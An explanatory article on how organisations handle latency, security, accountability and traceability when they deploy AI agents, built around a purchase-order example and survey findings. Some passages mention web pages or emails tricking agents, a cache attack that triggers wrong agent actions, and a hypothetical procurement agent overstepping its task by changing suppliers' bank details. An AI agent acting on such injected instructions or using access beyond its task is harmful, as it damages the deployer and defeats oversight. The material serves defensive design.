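# Latency, security, accountability and traceability in organisations' use of AI agents

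## What organisations ask of an agent besides correct answers

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, chooses and carries out a series of actions using software tools. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text, an agent can query a database, send an email or place an order itself. Companies use agents for insurance paperwork, customer service, software maintenance and office administration, mostly to save working hours.

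When software acts for a company, the company needs it to finish in time (latency) and stay within its permissions (security). The company also needs a record that someone can check (traceability) and a person who answers for what happened (accountability). These needs apply even when the agent's output is faultless. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) lists ways a model that can act may fail besides giving a wrong answer: it may pick the wrong tool, obey a malicious instruction, expose sensitive information, break a company policy or go beyond its approved scope.

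### One run of a purchase-order agent

Suppose a manufacturer has put an agent in charge of its purchasing mailbox. The agent reads suppliers' emails and creates purchase orders in the company's ordering system. One morning a supplier offers 400 valves at €11.80 each and promises to hold the price until noon.

The language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open the mailbox or the ordering system itself. The harness is the ordinary code around the model that builds its input, runs its tool calls and keeps its records. It starts the run by sending the model one long input made up of the company's instructions, a description of each tool the model may request, and the supplier's email.

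The model replies with a tool call, which is a request to outside software in a fixed format that the harness can parse. This one looks up the supplier in the company's records. The harness runs the query, adds the result (an approved supplier, payment within 30 days) to the input, and sends the whole input to the model again, because the model retains nothing from the previous call. A model call, a tool call and its result make up one step. In the second step, the model requests the factory's open orders for parts and finds one for 400 valves at no more than €12 each. In the third, it requests a purchase order for 400 valves at €11.80 each, €4,720 in total, and the ordering system returns an order number. In the fourth, the model writes a one-line summary and requests no tool, so the harness ends the run.

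Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The loop matters because nobody wrote the sequence of steps in advance. If the supplier had been missing from the records, the model might have searched the web, written to a buyer or placed the order anyway. A conventional script would have run the same queries in the same order every morning, so its owner would have needed to check them only once.

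It also matters whether a rule is in the model's instructions or in the harness. The company can tell the model "never order above the factory's price limit", or have the harness reject any order above the limit. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers of agent products at IBM, who typically put such rules in the instructions. Eight worried that their agents would break the rules, and one of them said that "the constraints are not really constraints".

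### How a right order can still fail

Suppose that 400 valves at €11.80 is exactly what an experienced buyer would have ordered. The run can still let the company down.

Latency is the time from a request to its result, for one step or for a whole run. Every extra model call, tool and check adds to it. If an agent has to place an order before the supplier's price lapses at noon, but the supplier database responds slowly and the agent repeats the query several times, the order may go out at 12:10 with every field correct and the price no longer on offer. Average latency hides occasional delays like this. An agent that usually takes two minutes, but takes forty in one run out of a hundred, has a low average latency but a high tail latency, which is the latency of the slowest cases.

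Security means that the agent reads and changes only what its deployer (the organisation that puts it to use) has permitted, even when someone tries to trick it. If the agent writes back to the supplier to confirm the quantity before ordering, and pastes in the factory's request with its €12 ceiling, the order can still be right, but the supplier now knows how much more the company would have paid. A run can also be insecure even if nothing goes wrong during it. If the agent works under the purchasing manager's login, it can change suppliers' bank details, which no order requires. That breaks the rule of least privilege, under which an agent gets only the access its present task needs, and a different email may trick the agent into misusing that access months later.

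Accountability is the ability to determine whether rules were kept and who must answer for it if they were not. In this company, a buyer must approve any order above €4,000. The approval box on the valve order is ticked, but the tick came from an account that the agent shares with two older programs, so it does not show whether a buyer approved the order. If none did, the purchasing department can blame the IT team that runs the harness, the IT team can blame the vendor that sold it, and the vendor can blame the instructions that the purchasing department wrote.

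An auditor may ask the following spring why the company bought from this supplier when another had offered the same valves at €11.50. To answer, the company needs traceability, the ability to follow an outcome back to the inputs, decisions and permissions that led to it. If the harness saved only the model's closing summary, nobody can tell whether the agent saw the cheaper offer and rejected it or never looked. A trace, the run's recorded sequence of model calls, tool calls and results, would probably settle the question inside the company. To convince an outsider, the company needs an audit trail, which is a more complete and better protected record.

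A company can have accountability without traceability, and the reverse. A full trace of an agent's purchase may show that no buyer approved the order, but not who was responsible for seeking approval. If there is no trace, a manager who has signed for the agent's actions is accountable for the order but cannot explain it.

Of the 35 developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed, 16 spoke of actions that nobody could explain or trace, 14 of agents leaking personal data or company secrets, eight of unclear responsibility, four of delays that build up across the parts of a system, and three of attackers taking over the agent. One developer's clients in regulated fields wanted records of "each and every step". The developers disagreed about responsibility. One considered the agent an office tool and would blame the worker who used it badly, while another thought it wrong to dismiss an employee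 for an agent's mistake. These interview counts show who raised a subject in an hour-long conversation at a single company, so they are a poor guide to how common each problem is. They do show that developers encounter these requirements in ordinary product work. Twenty-two developers said risk controls added engineering costs, and 12 described a trade-off between controls and the agent's performance.

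### What 20 teams and 306 survey responses show

The most detailed public account of agents at work comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, a study by researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, the University of Illinois, IBM and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams, 14 with a system in full production and six in a final pilot. They also collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents. Of these, 86 concerned systems in production or pilot use, which the authors call deployed agents. Every question was optional, so most of the figures for deployed agents rest on far fewer than 86 answers:

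| Subject of the question | Result for deployed agents | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longest acceptable response time | 66% minutes or longer; 17% no limit set | 53 |
| Steps before a person must step in | 68% at most ten; 47% at most four | 60 |
| Main users | 52% employees; 40% outside customers; 8% other software | 67 |
| Data | 69% retrieve confidential or sensitive data | 27–29 |
| Latency as an obstacle | 15% critical; 59% marginal | 27–29 |
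| Challenge ranked first | 38% core technical performance; 17% compliance and user trust; 3% transparency and governance | 29 |

The interviews largely explain why the teams tolerated slow responses. Most of these agents do work that a person would otherwise do, and an agent that needs five minutes is fast compared with a busy colleague who needs an hour. Fifteen of the 20 teams could let their agents work in the background while the user did something else, and some ran requests in hourly or overnight batches. The other five needed responses in real time. Two of those built voice agents, which have to keep up with human conversation, and latency was their main difficulty. The purchase-order agent could also work in the background, except perhaps on days when a price expires at noon.

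The step limits look deliberate. When Pan and colleagues added prototypes and research systems to the sample, longer runs became more common, which suggests that teams tighten the limits as they approach production. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also had their agents follow a workflow that people had laid out beforehand. One agent for insurance approvals always checked coverage, then medical necessity, then risks, and had freedom only within each stage. The four-step valve order would fall well within the limits most teams set.

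The interviewed teams also handled security by restricting their agents. Six gave their agents read-only access. In purchasing, such an agent would draft the order and a buyer would enter it. Three teams used sandboxes, isolated copies of the real environment in which an agent can act without touching live systems. One put wrapper interfaces between the agent and its production tools, which exposed a few simplified functions and hid the internals. One gave the agent the same permissions as the person using it, but reported that agents could get around these limits when tools and documents had conflicting permissions. At most 11 of the 20 teams described any of these measures. The number may be lower because the paper uses one agent for diagnosing outages as an example of both read-only access and wrapper interfaces.

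The teams reportedly put quality and correctness ahead of security and got most of their security as a by-product of limiting what their agents could do. Such limits protect against some dangers better than others. A read-only agent cannot place a fraudulent order, but it can still see confidential prices and repeat them to someone who should not have them. About seven in ten of the deployed agents retrieved confidential data.

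The ranking of challenges needs careful reading, because it could be mistaken for proof that engineers do not care about accountability. There were only 29 answers, so 38% is 11 people, 17% is five and 3% is one. The five categories were also broad. Latency was part of "core technical performance", along with reliability and scalability. Security came under integration with existing systems, accountability under transparency and governance, and the version records an auditor would want under data and model integrity. Nobody could rank latency, security, accountability or traceability separately. According to the paper, a low rank shows a lower priority relative to the other categories, and does not mean that teams have solved the problem or think it unimportant. Half of the agents served colleagues, and many had a person checking the output, so it makes sense that reliability came first.

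Pan and colleagues found participants through their own professional networks, at events for agent builders and on social media. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, with a few in Europe, and company policy limited who could talk. The researchers offer the results as evidence of how practitioners deploy agents and warn against using them as fixed estimates of how common anything is. The study also focuses on deployed agents, so the 86 do not include projects that ended because the agent was too slow or the security department refused it. The figures therefore probably understate how often these requirements stop a project.

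### Why LangChain found latency to be a bigger problem

A second survey from the same year seems to conflict with the finding that most deployed agents can take minutes to respond. LangChain, which makes software for building and monitoring agents, ran a public survey from 18 November to 2 December 2025 and received 1,340 responses. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, quality is the most cited barrier to production, at 32%, and latency is second, at 20%.

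Differences between the survey questions explain much of the apparent disagreement. The 66% in *Measuring Agents in Production* describes how long a result may take, while LangChain's 20% describes what stands in the way of production. A team that allows its agent five minutes still has a latency problem if the agent takes twelve. A closer match for LangChain's figure is the share of deployed agents for which latency was a critical obstacle, which was 15%, or four answers out of 27. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 6% to 32%, so the two surveys do not clearly disagree. In both, a substantial minority of respondents named latency as a serious barrier.

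LangChain attributes the result to agents moving into customer service and code generation, where users wait for responses. This fits what the voice-agent teams reported, but it is a less convincing explanation for the gap between the surveys, because 40% of the deployed agents in the earlier study already served outside customers, while customer service was the main use for 26.5% of LangChain's respondents. The mix of respondents may matter more. Only 57% of LangChain's respondents had an agent in production, so the survey also covers projects that latency was still holding back. Almost half worked at companies with fewer than 100 people, and 63% worked in technology. Among respondents at companies with more than 2,000 employees, security ranked second at 24.9%, ahead of latency.

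*Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (2026), a study of practitioners, found that latency lowered users' confidence in agents, as did errors and invented facts. Teams responded with staged rollouts, starting with simple tasks and adding autonomy gradually. A purchasing department that waits ten minutes for every order may well go back to typing orders in by hand, even if the agent gets them all right.

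### What has changed since 2025

Surveys of agent use are hard to compare because "in production" can mean very different things. LangChain's figure was 57%. Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025), also from a vendor, puts it at 95 of 1,837 respondents, or about 5%. The data company Confluent surveyed 4,625 IT leaders in 14 countries and found 32% for 2026, up from 29% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Most agentic AI projects in production have stalled over data problems*. Changes within one survey series are more informative than differences between series, though they may partly reflect a change in respondents from one round to the next.

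*How are AI agents used?* (2026) examines 177,000 tools built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Tools that change something, rather than only read or reason, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Software-related tools account for 90% of use, so this is weak evidence about purchasing departments in general, but the paper also identifies financial transactions as a fast-growing area of potentially high-stakes actions. If this growth continues, fewer organisations will be able to rely on read-only access for security, as with the read-only agents of 2025.

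The longest runs have grown as well. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures on how long its programming agent, Claude Code, works in a single turn. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between late 2025 and early 2026. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, according to the newsletter Latent Space, and almost every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. In a small number of runs, the agent therefore had far more time to act before anyone looked.

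Executives describe their priorities quite differently from the engineers of 2025. KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026), a survey of 130 leaders of large US companies, found that 75% considered security, compliance and auditability the most critical requirements for deploying agents. This result is only loosely comparable with the single engineer who ranked governance first, because KPMG's category includes security. The engineers were also ranking difficulties in their own development work, while the executives were setting conditions for approval, so both groups' answers could be true of the same agent. KPMG sells audit and advisory services and has an interest in the subject. The software vendor DataRobot (2026) found a similar emphasis among 413 practitioners and leaders, 73% of whom named security risks as a barrier to using agents for mission-critical work.

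A later round of KPMG's survey, published in September 2026, found that 62% of large organisations were building, testing or deploying agents, and 70% tracked performance on real-time dashboards. Only 49% had defined high-risk situations in which AI may not decide by itself. The purchasing company's €4,000 rule defines one such situation.

Willingness to let agents act without approval seems to have fallen during 2026, at least among the readers of one technology publication. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two VentureBeat surveys about agents that change live software systems. Among organisations that deploy autonomous agents, the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% in July to 42% in August. There is reason to doubt such a large change in one month, because the August survey had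 140 respondents, both groups were self-selected, and more of the August group had the final say on AI purchases. But among respondents with the final say, the share that allowed changes without review, or was building towards it, also fell, from 88% to 61%. The surveys do not identify a cause, but organisations had some reason for caution. Of those that test before release, 61% had seen at least one agent or language-model feature pass its tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year.

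Organisations have continued to keep agents within narrow bounds, even with models newer than those of 2025. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), a study of twelve companies, found many capable agents but little autonomous use of them in production. Such use depended on whether the company could limit the information an agent accessed and the output it produced. Lorica's *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (November 2026) reviewed examples from banks, utilities, manufacturers and retailers, and found much the same. At the US utility Duke Energy, agents coordinate simulations for grid planning, and engineers review the results and decide. DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, with people responsible for the final analysis. Most of the published results Lorica reviewed came from vendors or the companies themselves, and he advises some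 scepticism about their numbers.

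## How long an agent takes, and what is risked to make it faster

The steps of the valve order run one after another, because each model call needs the result of the tool call before it. The latency L of such a run is a sum over its steps:

L = Σ (Mᵢ + Tᵢ + Cᵢ + Wᵢ)

In step i, Mᵢ is the time the model takes, Tᵢ the time the tool takes, Cᵢ the time automatic checks take, and Wᵢ the time the run spends waiting, for instance in a server's queue or for a person to reply.

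Suppose each of the four model calls takes six seconds, each of the three tool calls takes one second, and checking the order takes another second. The agent then needs 28 seconds. But the order is above €4,000, so a buyer has to approve it. If that takes 20 minutes, 98% of the latency is waiting for approval. A model twice as fast would save 12 seconds.

Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, analysed 35,037 sessions from one day of a coding agent's production use. In the median session, the model and tools were working for 20% of the time. The rest was spent waiting for a person's approval, another agent's result or the next instruction, and most of these pauses lasted between one and ten minutes.

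### Model time and tool time

When no person is delaying the run, it is less clear what takes the time, and two benchmarks from 2026 seem to disagree. Chang and colleagues built AgentSysBench, a set of ten agent applications, and timed 64,924 model calls and 118,274 tool calls. In five of the ten applications, tools and the environments they run in took most of the time or about as much as the model. The desktop took over 70% of the time for an agent that operates a computer desktop, and the experiments took 90% for one that runs machine-learning experiments.

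Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf*, recorded eight applications and replayed their model calls on a server under different loads. A model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which took 60% to 98% of the latency when the server was not saturated. Reading the input took only 4% on average in seven of the eight applications.

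Both results can be right, because the bottleneck depends on the work and on how the company serves the model. The XPerf applications mostly use web search, databases and a command line, and none runs experiments for hours. The bottleneck can also move within a single application. When Chang and colleagues gave the programming agent Claude Code six types of request, the model took up to 90% of the time on some and tools took up to 84% on others. When they let the desktop agent's server process four requests together instead of one, the time per token rose from 7 to 30 milliseconds, and the model replaced the desktop as the slowest part. Queuing can also become the largest part of the latency, and took up to 69% of it at the highest request rate in the XPerf tests.

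A company therefore needs to time its own agent under its own load before it pays for a faster model, and one measurement may mislead it. Wang and colleagues ran identical coding requests twice with the same random seed. The number of model calls per request differed by an average of 12.9 between the runs, though a typical request needed only 17. Average latency was 25% lower in the second run, although nothing had been improved. A company that had installed a new server between the runs could easily have credited it with the difference.

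### How slow steps add up

If each step has a 1% chance of being slow, and the steps are independent, the chance that a run of n steps includes at least one slow step is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 4% for the four-step valve order and about 39% for a run of 50 steps. Delays that look rare to whoever maintains the supplier database are therefore routine for an agent that does long tasks. Assuming independence simplifies the problem, since a database that is slow for one query is probably slow for the next. When slow steps cluster like this, fewer runs are delayed, but those runs have several delays.

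Some tool calls take much longer than the typical one. *SPORK* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reports that in *BrowseComp*, a benchmark of web research tasks, the median tool delay was 1.19 seconds and the 95th percentile was 70 seconds. At that rate, a run with ten such calls has a 40% chance of at least one wait of 70 seconds or more. *AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in command-line work, where the 17% of calls that lasted a second or longer made up 97% of all tool time.

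Agents themselves cause some of the tail latency. In the XPerf tests, the 95th percentile of latency was up to 6.6 times the median, mainly because agents that were making no progress kept requesting more calls.

Model calls also fail. *State of AI Engineering*, a report by the monitoring software company Datadog, draws on records from more than a thousand of the company's customers. In February 2026, 5% of their model calls returned an error, and 60% of those errors came from rate limits, the caps that providers set on usage. In March the error rate was 2%, and rate limits caused almost a third of the errors, or nearly 8.4 million. If failures are independent, a run with four model calls has a 19% chance of at least one failure at February's rate and an 8% chance at March's.

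The usual response to a failed call is to retry it, which adds a pause and a second call. If 5% of calls fail at random, retries add only about 5% to the number of calls. But rate-limit errors occur when capacity has run out, so retries add to the load that caused them. Datadog warns that this can grow into a sustained failure and recommends queues, pauses between attempts and spare capacity, but gives no figure for how often it happens.

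Retrying a tool call can do more harm than retrying a model call. If the ordering system creates the valve order but its reply gets lost, a harness that repeats the request places the order twice and buys 800 valves. A unique number on each request would let the ordering system detect the repeat. None of these studies counted such duplicates, so the risk is inferred.

### Live work

Whether an agent takes 28 seconds or three minutes hardly matters when it is working through a mailbox, and most of the deployed agents surveyed in 2025 could take minutes. Delay matters a great deal on the telephone, because the most common gap between two people's turns in conversation is under 200 milliseconds.

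*Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta et al., 2026) tested agents that negotiate freight prices. A program played the same recorded lines to three systems and timed the answers from the listener's side. Two systems, built with the frameworks Pipecat and LiveKit, chain together speech recognition, a language model and speech synthesis. The third uses GPT-Live, an OpenAI model that takes in and produces speech directly. Each system's latency figures come from 77 calls, and the last row comes from a separate test of 15.

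| Result | Pipecat | LiveKit | GPT-Live |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median wait for an answer | 2.6 s | 3.1 s | 2.4 s |
| 95th percentile | 4.6 s | 4.6 s | 4.8 s |
| Time added by a tool call | 1.0 s | 1.1 s | 0.9 s |
| Error rate on spoken amounts | 13.0% | 12.6% | 2.9% |
| Calls where an "ok" spoken over the agent led to a registered agreement | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

A tool call added more delay than the choice of system did. All three systems are slow by human standards, but *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, is more lenient. It counts an answer as late from 2.75 seconds, or from four seconds if the agent used a tool. By that measure, the median answers in the freight test were on time, but the slowest 5% were late in every system.

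Vendors' latency figures can leave out part of the wait. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) treats the delay before the first sound as a time budget shared between detecting that the caller has finished, recognising the speech, starting the model's reply, synthesising it and playing it. Pipecat's and LiveKit's measurements omit the time the sound spends travelling, and were 9% and 22% shorter, respectively, than the listener's wait. OpenAI's published figure of 0.8 seconds for GPT-Live covers only part of the 2.4 seconds the listener waited.

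A voice agent can fill the silence with a phrase such as "Let me check on that". In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), a system called Ultravox almost always did this. It spoke its first word after 3.9 seconds, among the fastest times, but took 6.0 seconds to call its tool, longer than any other system, which delays the result for the caller.

The "ok" calls show how quick turn-taking can create a commitment. People say "ok" or "uh-huh" to signal that they are listening. With default settings, Pipecat and LiveKit stopped at almost every such sound and often passed it to the model as the carrier's answer, which could then count as acceptance of a price. Popoca Moran and colleagues did not test these small counts statistically, so we can tell from them that the error happens but little about how often. An agent that bought valves by phone could read the price back and wait for an explicit yes,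 which would add another turn of two or three seconds.

### Step limits and smaller models

The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed commonly contained latency with a hard limit on steps or model calls, usually set by rule of thumb. Such limits seem to reduce the longest delays. DeerFlow and MagenticOne were the two exceptions to the long delays in the XPerf tests. DeerFlow, a research agent, has a strict cap on searches, and MagenticOne has a supervising agent that ends a run when it detects a stall.

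A limit adds the risk that the run stops halfway, perhaps after the agent has created an order but before it has told the factory. Wang and colleagues measured time but not how many tasks were completed, so their results do not show how much useful work a limit cuts off.

A smaller or faster model shortens only the model's part of each step. Chang and colleagues switched the writing and summarising in a research agent from a model that produced 21 tokens per second to one that produced 51. The new model was 2.4 times as fast, but the total time fell by only 29%, from 14 hours to 10, because much of the rest of the time went on preparing documents for search. They did not report whether the finished research got worse.

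Tests on customer-service tasks give some indication of how much success rates fall with weaker models. In *τ-Voice* (2026), GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, completed 85% of the tasks in text, and GPT-4.1, which does not, completed 54%. The best live voice agent completed 51% with clean audio and 38% with background noise, varied accents and natural interruptions. These models differ in more than speed, so the results are only a rough guide to how much accuracy is lost by answering fast, and newer voice models may have narrowed the gap between voice and text.

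Companies can also adapt a model to their own task. Four of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed had an explicit latency limit. Three of them had trained their models further, and the fourth used caching.

### Reusing earlier work

Caching means keeping a result so that the system need not produce it again. How risky this is depends on what the system keeps.

The safest form of reuse caches the model's internal computation for the beginning of an input, so at the next step the model can skip the instructions and history it has already processed and still write a fresh answer. In Datadog's records, only 28% of calls to models that support this used any cached input, although fixed instructions made up 69% of all input. A small mistake can prevent reuse. DeerFlow put the current time at the start of its instructions, so every input began differently and less than 1% of it could be reused.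 After Wang and colleagues removed the time, the share rose to about 30% at low load.

Stored computation in this kind of cache can expire while an agent waits for approval. In the production coding agent that Chang and colleagues studied, it expired after five minutes, and 59.4% of sessions lost some of it at least once. If a buyer takes 20 minutes to approve the valve order, the next model call may have to process the whole history again.

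A second kind of cache stores tool results. In a search application that Chang and colleagues examined, 27% of the distinct queries recurred within a day, and these made up 67.3% of all searches. Storing results for ten minutes removed 35.2% of the redundant calls and saved 19.3% of total search time.

The number of reused results that were out of date is unknown. A ten-minute-old result may be harmless for a web search but too old for the factory's list of open orders. If a buyer ordered the valves by hand five minutes ago, the cached list still shows them as needed, and the agent orders them again. A shared cache can also give results to the wrong user. A price list that the agent retrieved for the purchasing manager could reach someone in another department who has no right to see it. *Local-Splitter* (2026), a study of coding agents, recommends separate caches for each workspace and short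 expiry times. These precautions are sensible, but the study did not measure the errors they prevent either.

The error rate is better known for semantic caches, which return a stored answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one. Similarly worded questions can need different answers, as when two requests for valves differ only in diameter. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, replayed chat, classification and search queries and set limits on the share of wrong answers. A cache with a fixed similarity threshold of 0.97 gave up to ten times the allowed share. The strictest limit was 0.5%, so in the worst case about one query in twenty got a wrong answer.

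Cui and colleagues then built a cache that estimates the risk of reusing each stored answer. It still sends a random share of the questions it could have answered to the model, compares the answers, and becomes stricter when errors build up. It stayed within the error limit in all 15 test settings and cut average latency by 32% at the highest load. So this risk can be controlled, at least for questions, if the company keeps paying for some of the model calls it could have avoided.

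*From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) demonstrated that an attacker who shares a semantic cache with other users can deliberately cause it to return the wrong response or trigger the wrong agent action. Looser matching lets the cache save time more often, but also makes this attack easier.

Prebuilt actions take reuse a step further. One team in Pan and colleagues' study built a database of request types and the tool calls each one needs. Its agent finds the most similar type and uses the stored calls without any reasoning by the model, which cut response times by orders of magnitude. The paper does not give an error rate for this method.

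*Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) describes GenCache, which generates small programs that fill in a response from the details of a new request. On 10,000 synthetic shopping requests with regular wording, it answered over 97% from the cache, and about 2% of the cached responses had an incorrect or unusable entry for the item. At that rate, about one in fifty cached purchase orders would be wrong. When the verbs varied, GenCache answered 84% from the cache and made more mistakes. It can delete a faulty program, but only after something has detected the error.

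### Starting actions early

Some tool calls can run at the same time. The supplier lookup and the search for open orders both depend only on the email, so the model could request them together. The harness would then wait only as long as the slower call takes, and the run would need one fewer model call. However, in two benchmarks that Bai and colleagues cite, only 15% to 25% of tool calls could run in parallel with the previous one. Parallel calls also arrive in bursts, which can exhaust a rate limit, and some turn out to be unnecessary, such as the search for open orders when the supplier is not approved. These drawbacks are plausible, but the studies here did not measure them separately.

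Speculative execution goes further and starts a likely next action before the model has decided on it. In SPORK, the system of Bai and colleagues, it works as follows:

1. The model begins to reason about its next step.
2. After the first token, a second copy of the request makes the same model name a tool call immediately.
3. If the model assigns a high enough probability to the tool's name, the harness runs the call while the main reasoning continues.
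4. When the reasoning ends, the harness compares the two calls. If the tool and every detail match, it uses the result it already has. Otherwise it discards that result and runs the correct call.

The early guess was the right tool in 75% to almost 100% of cases, depending on the benchmark. On the benchmark GAIA, the details matched exactly in 7.6% of cases when the guess was made at the start of the reasoning and in 97.5% when it was made at the end, so a later guess is more reliable but saves less time. With the full system, the 95th percentile of latency on GAIA fell from 131.9 to 108.1 seconds, and the accuracy of the final answers changed by no more than one percentage point.

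The obvious danger is that an unwanted action takes effect before the harness can stop it, as when a purchase order reaches the supplier. SPORK therefore speculates only with tools marked as read-only, whose results the harness can discard, and runs all others in the normal order. Even a read-only call can have consequences outside the company. If the early guess is a web search that contains the factory's €12 ceiling, the query has already disclosed that figure, even if the harness discards the result.

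AOSPEC, Chen and colleagues' system, can also run actions that change files before the model requests them. It runs them in isolated copies of the agent's working environment and keeps a copy only if the model later requests exactly that action and the real environment is still in the state that was copied. While a tool is running, AOSPEC also predicts its result and lets the model continue from the prediction, which it discards unless the real result is identical.

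The average time saved was 11.8% when the main model took 20 milliseconds per token and 32.5% when it took 1 millisecond, because tools take up a larger share of the total time when the model is fast. The longest run times fell the most. At 10 milliseconds per token, the median fell by 10.7%, while the 99th percentile fell by 42.8%, from 7,780 to 4,449 seconds. Chen and colleagues calculated these savings by replaying recorded runs, so those in live use may be larger or smaller.

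Most guessed actions are wasted. A single guess matched the recorded action 11% of the time, and a set of 32 guesses included it only 23.7% of the time. The company pays for the computing power, and its records should probably show the discarded actions too, since they ran. AOSPEC also excludes effects outside the file system, so it offers no safe way to place an order early. Both systems leave out the actions that could do lasting damage, so neither study measures how often speculation would cause it.

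An agent can also save time by acting on its guesses without comparing them with the choices it would make after reasoning. *Reducing Latency of LLM Search Agent via Speculation-based Algorithm-System Co-Design* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a search agent that skips the reasoning in its early steps. In the first step, 73.4% of the guesses matched the choices the model would have made after reasoning, but in later steps the share fell as low as 11%. The agent therefore scores its own guesses from 1 to 5 and returns to full reasoning when the scores are too low. Raising the threshold made the answers more accurate but the runs slower, and accuracy improved little above a threshold of 3. Overall, the system was up to 1.65 times as fast with comparable accuracy.

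This trade-off was measured on web searches, where a poor early query does little harm and may even find something useful. The result doesn't cover removing the checks an agent must pass before it makes a payment. In the 28-second valve order, dropping the automatic check would save one second and leave only the model's instructions to keep the price below €12.

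## Agent identities, permissions and isolation

Before an ordering system accepts an order for 400 valves, it has to establish who is placing it (authentication) and whether they are allowed to (authorisation). People usually log in with a password or a passkey. Software attaches a credential to each request. This is often an API key or a token, both of which are strings of characters that the receiving system can verify. Many of these are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who has a copy.

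A company's agent can use an employee's login, run under a service account (an account for software instead of a person), or have its own identity.

### Borrowed logins and shared accounts

The fastest way to start using an agent is to let it use an employee's login, which immediately gives it all of that employee's permissions. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by two identity specialists at NIST, the US standards agency, describes this as a common pattern and warns that it leaves gaps in accountability. If the valve agent works under the purchasing manager's login, the ordering system records that the manager placed the order. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) gives a worse example, in which a web page tricks an agent into exporting a customer list and the security logs show an employee running a legitimate export at two in the morning. Some products lead users to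 this arrangement. Railway, a software hosting company, offers a one-command set-up for coding agents, and in its sample session the agent ends up "signed in as you".

A service account separates the agent from the staff, but teams often reuse an old one. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical procurement agent that a team with a tight deadline puts on an existing account with broad purchasing rights. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has awarded contracts without competition, renewed others at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details during a data "fix", all of which the account permitted.

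In the valve company, the agent shares its account with two older programs. The account must have every permission that any of the three needs, so each of them can use all of those permissions. If one of the older programs updates suppliers' bank details, the agent can do so too. As with the tick in the approval box, the records do not show which of the three acted. If the agent misbehaves, the IT team cannot disable the account without stopping the other two programs.

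### An identity of its own

The most detailed public description of a separate identity for agents is in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard by engineers at companies including Amazon Web Services, Okta and OpenAI. The draft treats an agent as a workload, the usual term for a running program that needs credentials. The platform that starts the agent first checks what is running and where. If the result satisfies the company's policy, the platform issues a short-lived credential and renews it automatically while the agent runs. The credential is usually tied to a secret cryptographic key that the agent must prove it holds, so a stolen copy of the credential is useless without the key.

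The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) also proposes tying an agent's identity to the signature of its current code and model, and verifying it at every critical operation. An altered agent would then lose its access.

Short credential lifetimes matter because stored secrets leak. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who broke into Railway's systems on 20 October and decrypted some customers' stored variables, which are settings where programs commonly keep keys and passwords. The theft affected at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. A stolen key works until it expires or somebody replaces it, so one that expires within the hour is of little use the next day.

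Kasselman and colleagues also require that the language model never has access to credentials. In the valve run, the model requests a purchase order and the harness adds the credential to the outgoing request. A malicious email may still trick the model into requesting a bad order, but it cannot make the model reveal a key that was never in its input.

### Delegated access, step by step

An agent with its own identity often still acts for someone. OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may see your calendar, lets people pass on part of their access without handing over their password. For a buyer and the purchase-order agent, the procedure that Kasselman and colleagues recommend works like this:

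1. The harness sends the buyer's browser to the company's authorisation server, the system that issues tokens, and requests a specific right, such as creating purchase orders.
2. The buyer logs in there, preferably with a passkey, and approves the request. The agent never sees the login.
3. The server sends a one-time code to the agent through the browser.
4. The harness returns the code to the server and proves the agent's own identity with its short-lived credential.
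5. The server issues an access token.
6. The harness attaches the token to the valve order, and the ordering system examines the token before it accepts the order.

The token is a small signed record. For the valve order, its main fields could look like this:

| Field | Meaning | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| sub | Person for whom the agent acts | The buyer |
| client_id | Software that is acting | The purchase-order agent |
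| aud | System that may accept the token | The ordering system |
| scope | Rights granted | Create purchase orders |
| exp | Expiry time | 11:15 |

An OAuth extension from January 2020, RFC 8693, records the agent in a field called "act" instead. Either way, the ordering system can log both parties and accept only delegated actions that fall within the buyer's rights, the agent's rights and the token's scope, or R(buyer) ∩ R(agent) ∩ S. A shared account, by contrast, combines everyone's permissions.

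The token shows that the buyer let the agent place orders, but not that the buyer approved this one. For an order above €4,000, the server can send a confirmation request to the buyer's phone. Kasselman and colleagues do not count a click in the agent's own window as authorisation unless the server turns it into a grant. They also recommend transaction tokens for systems with several internal services. Each token applies to a single transaction, so someone who stole one from a log file could not reuse it with the amount changed from €4,720 to €47,200.

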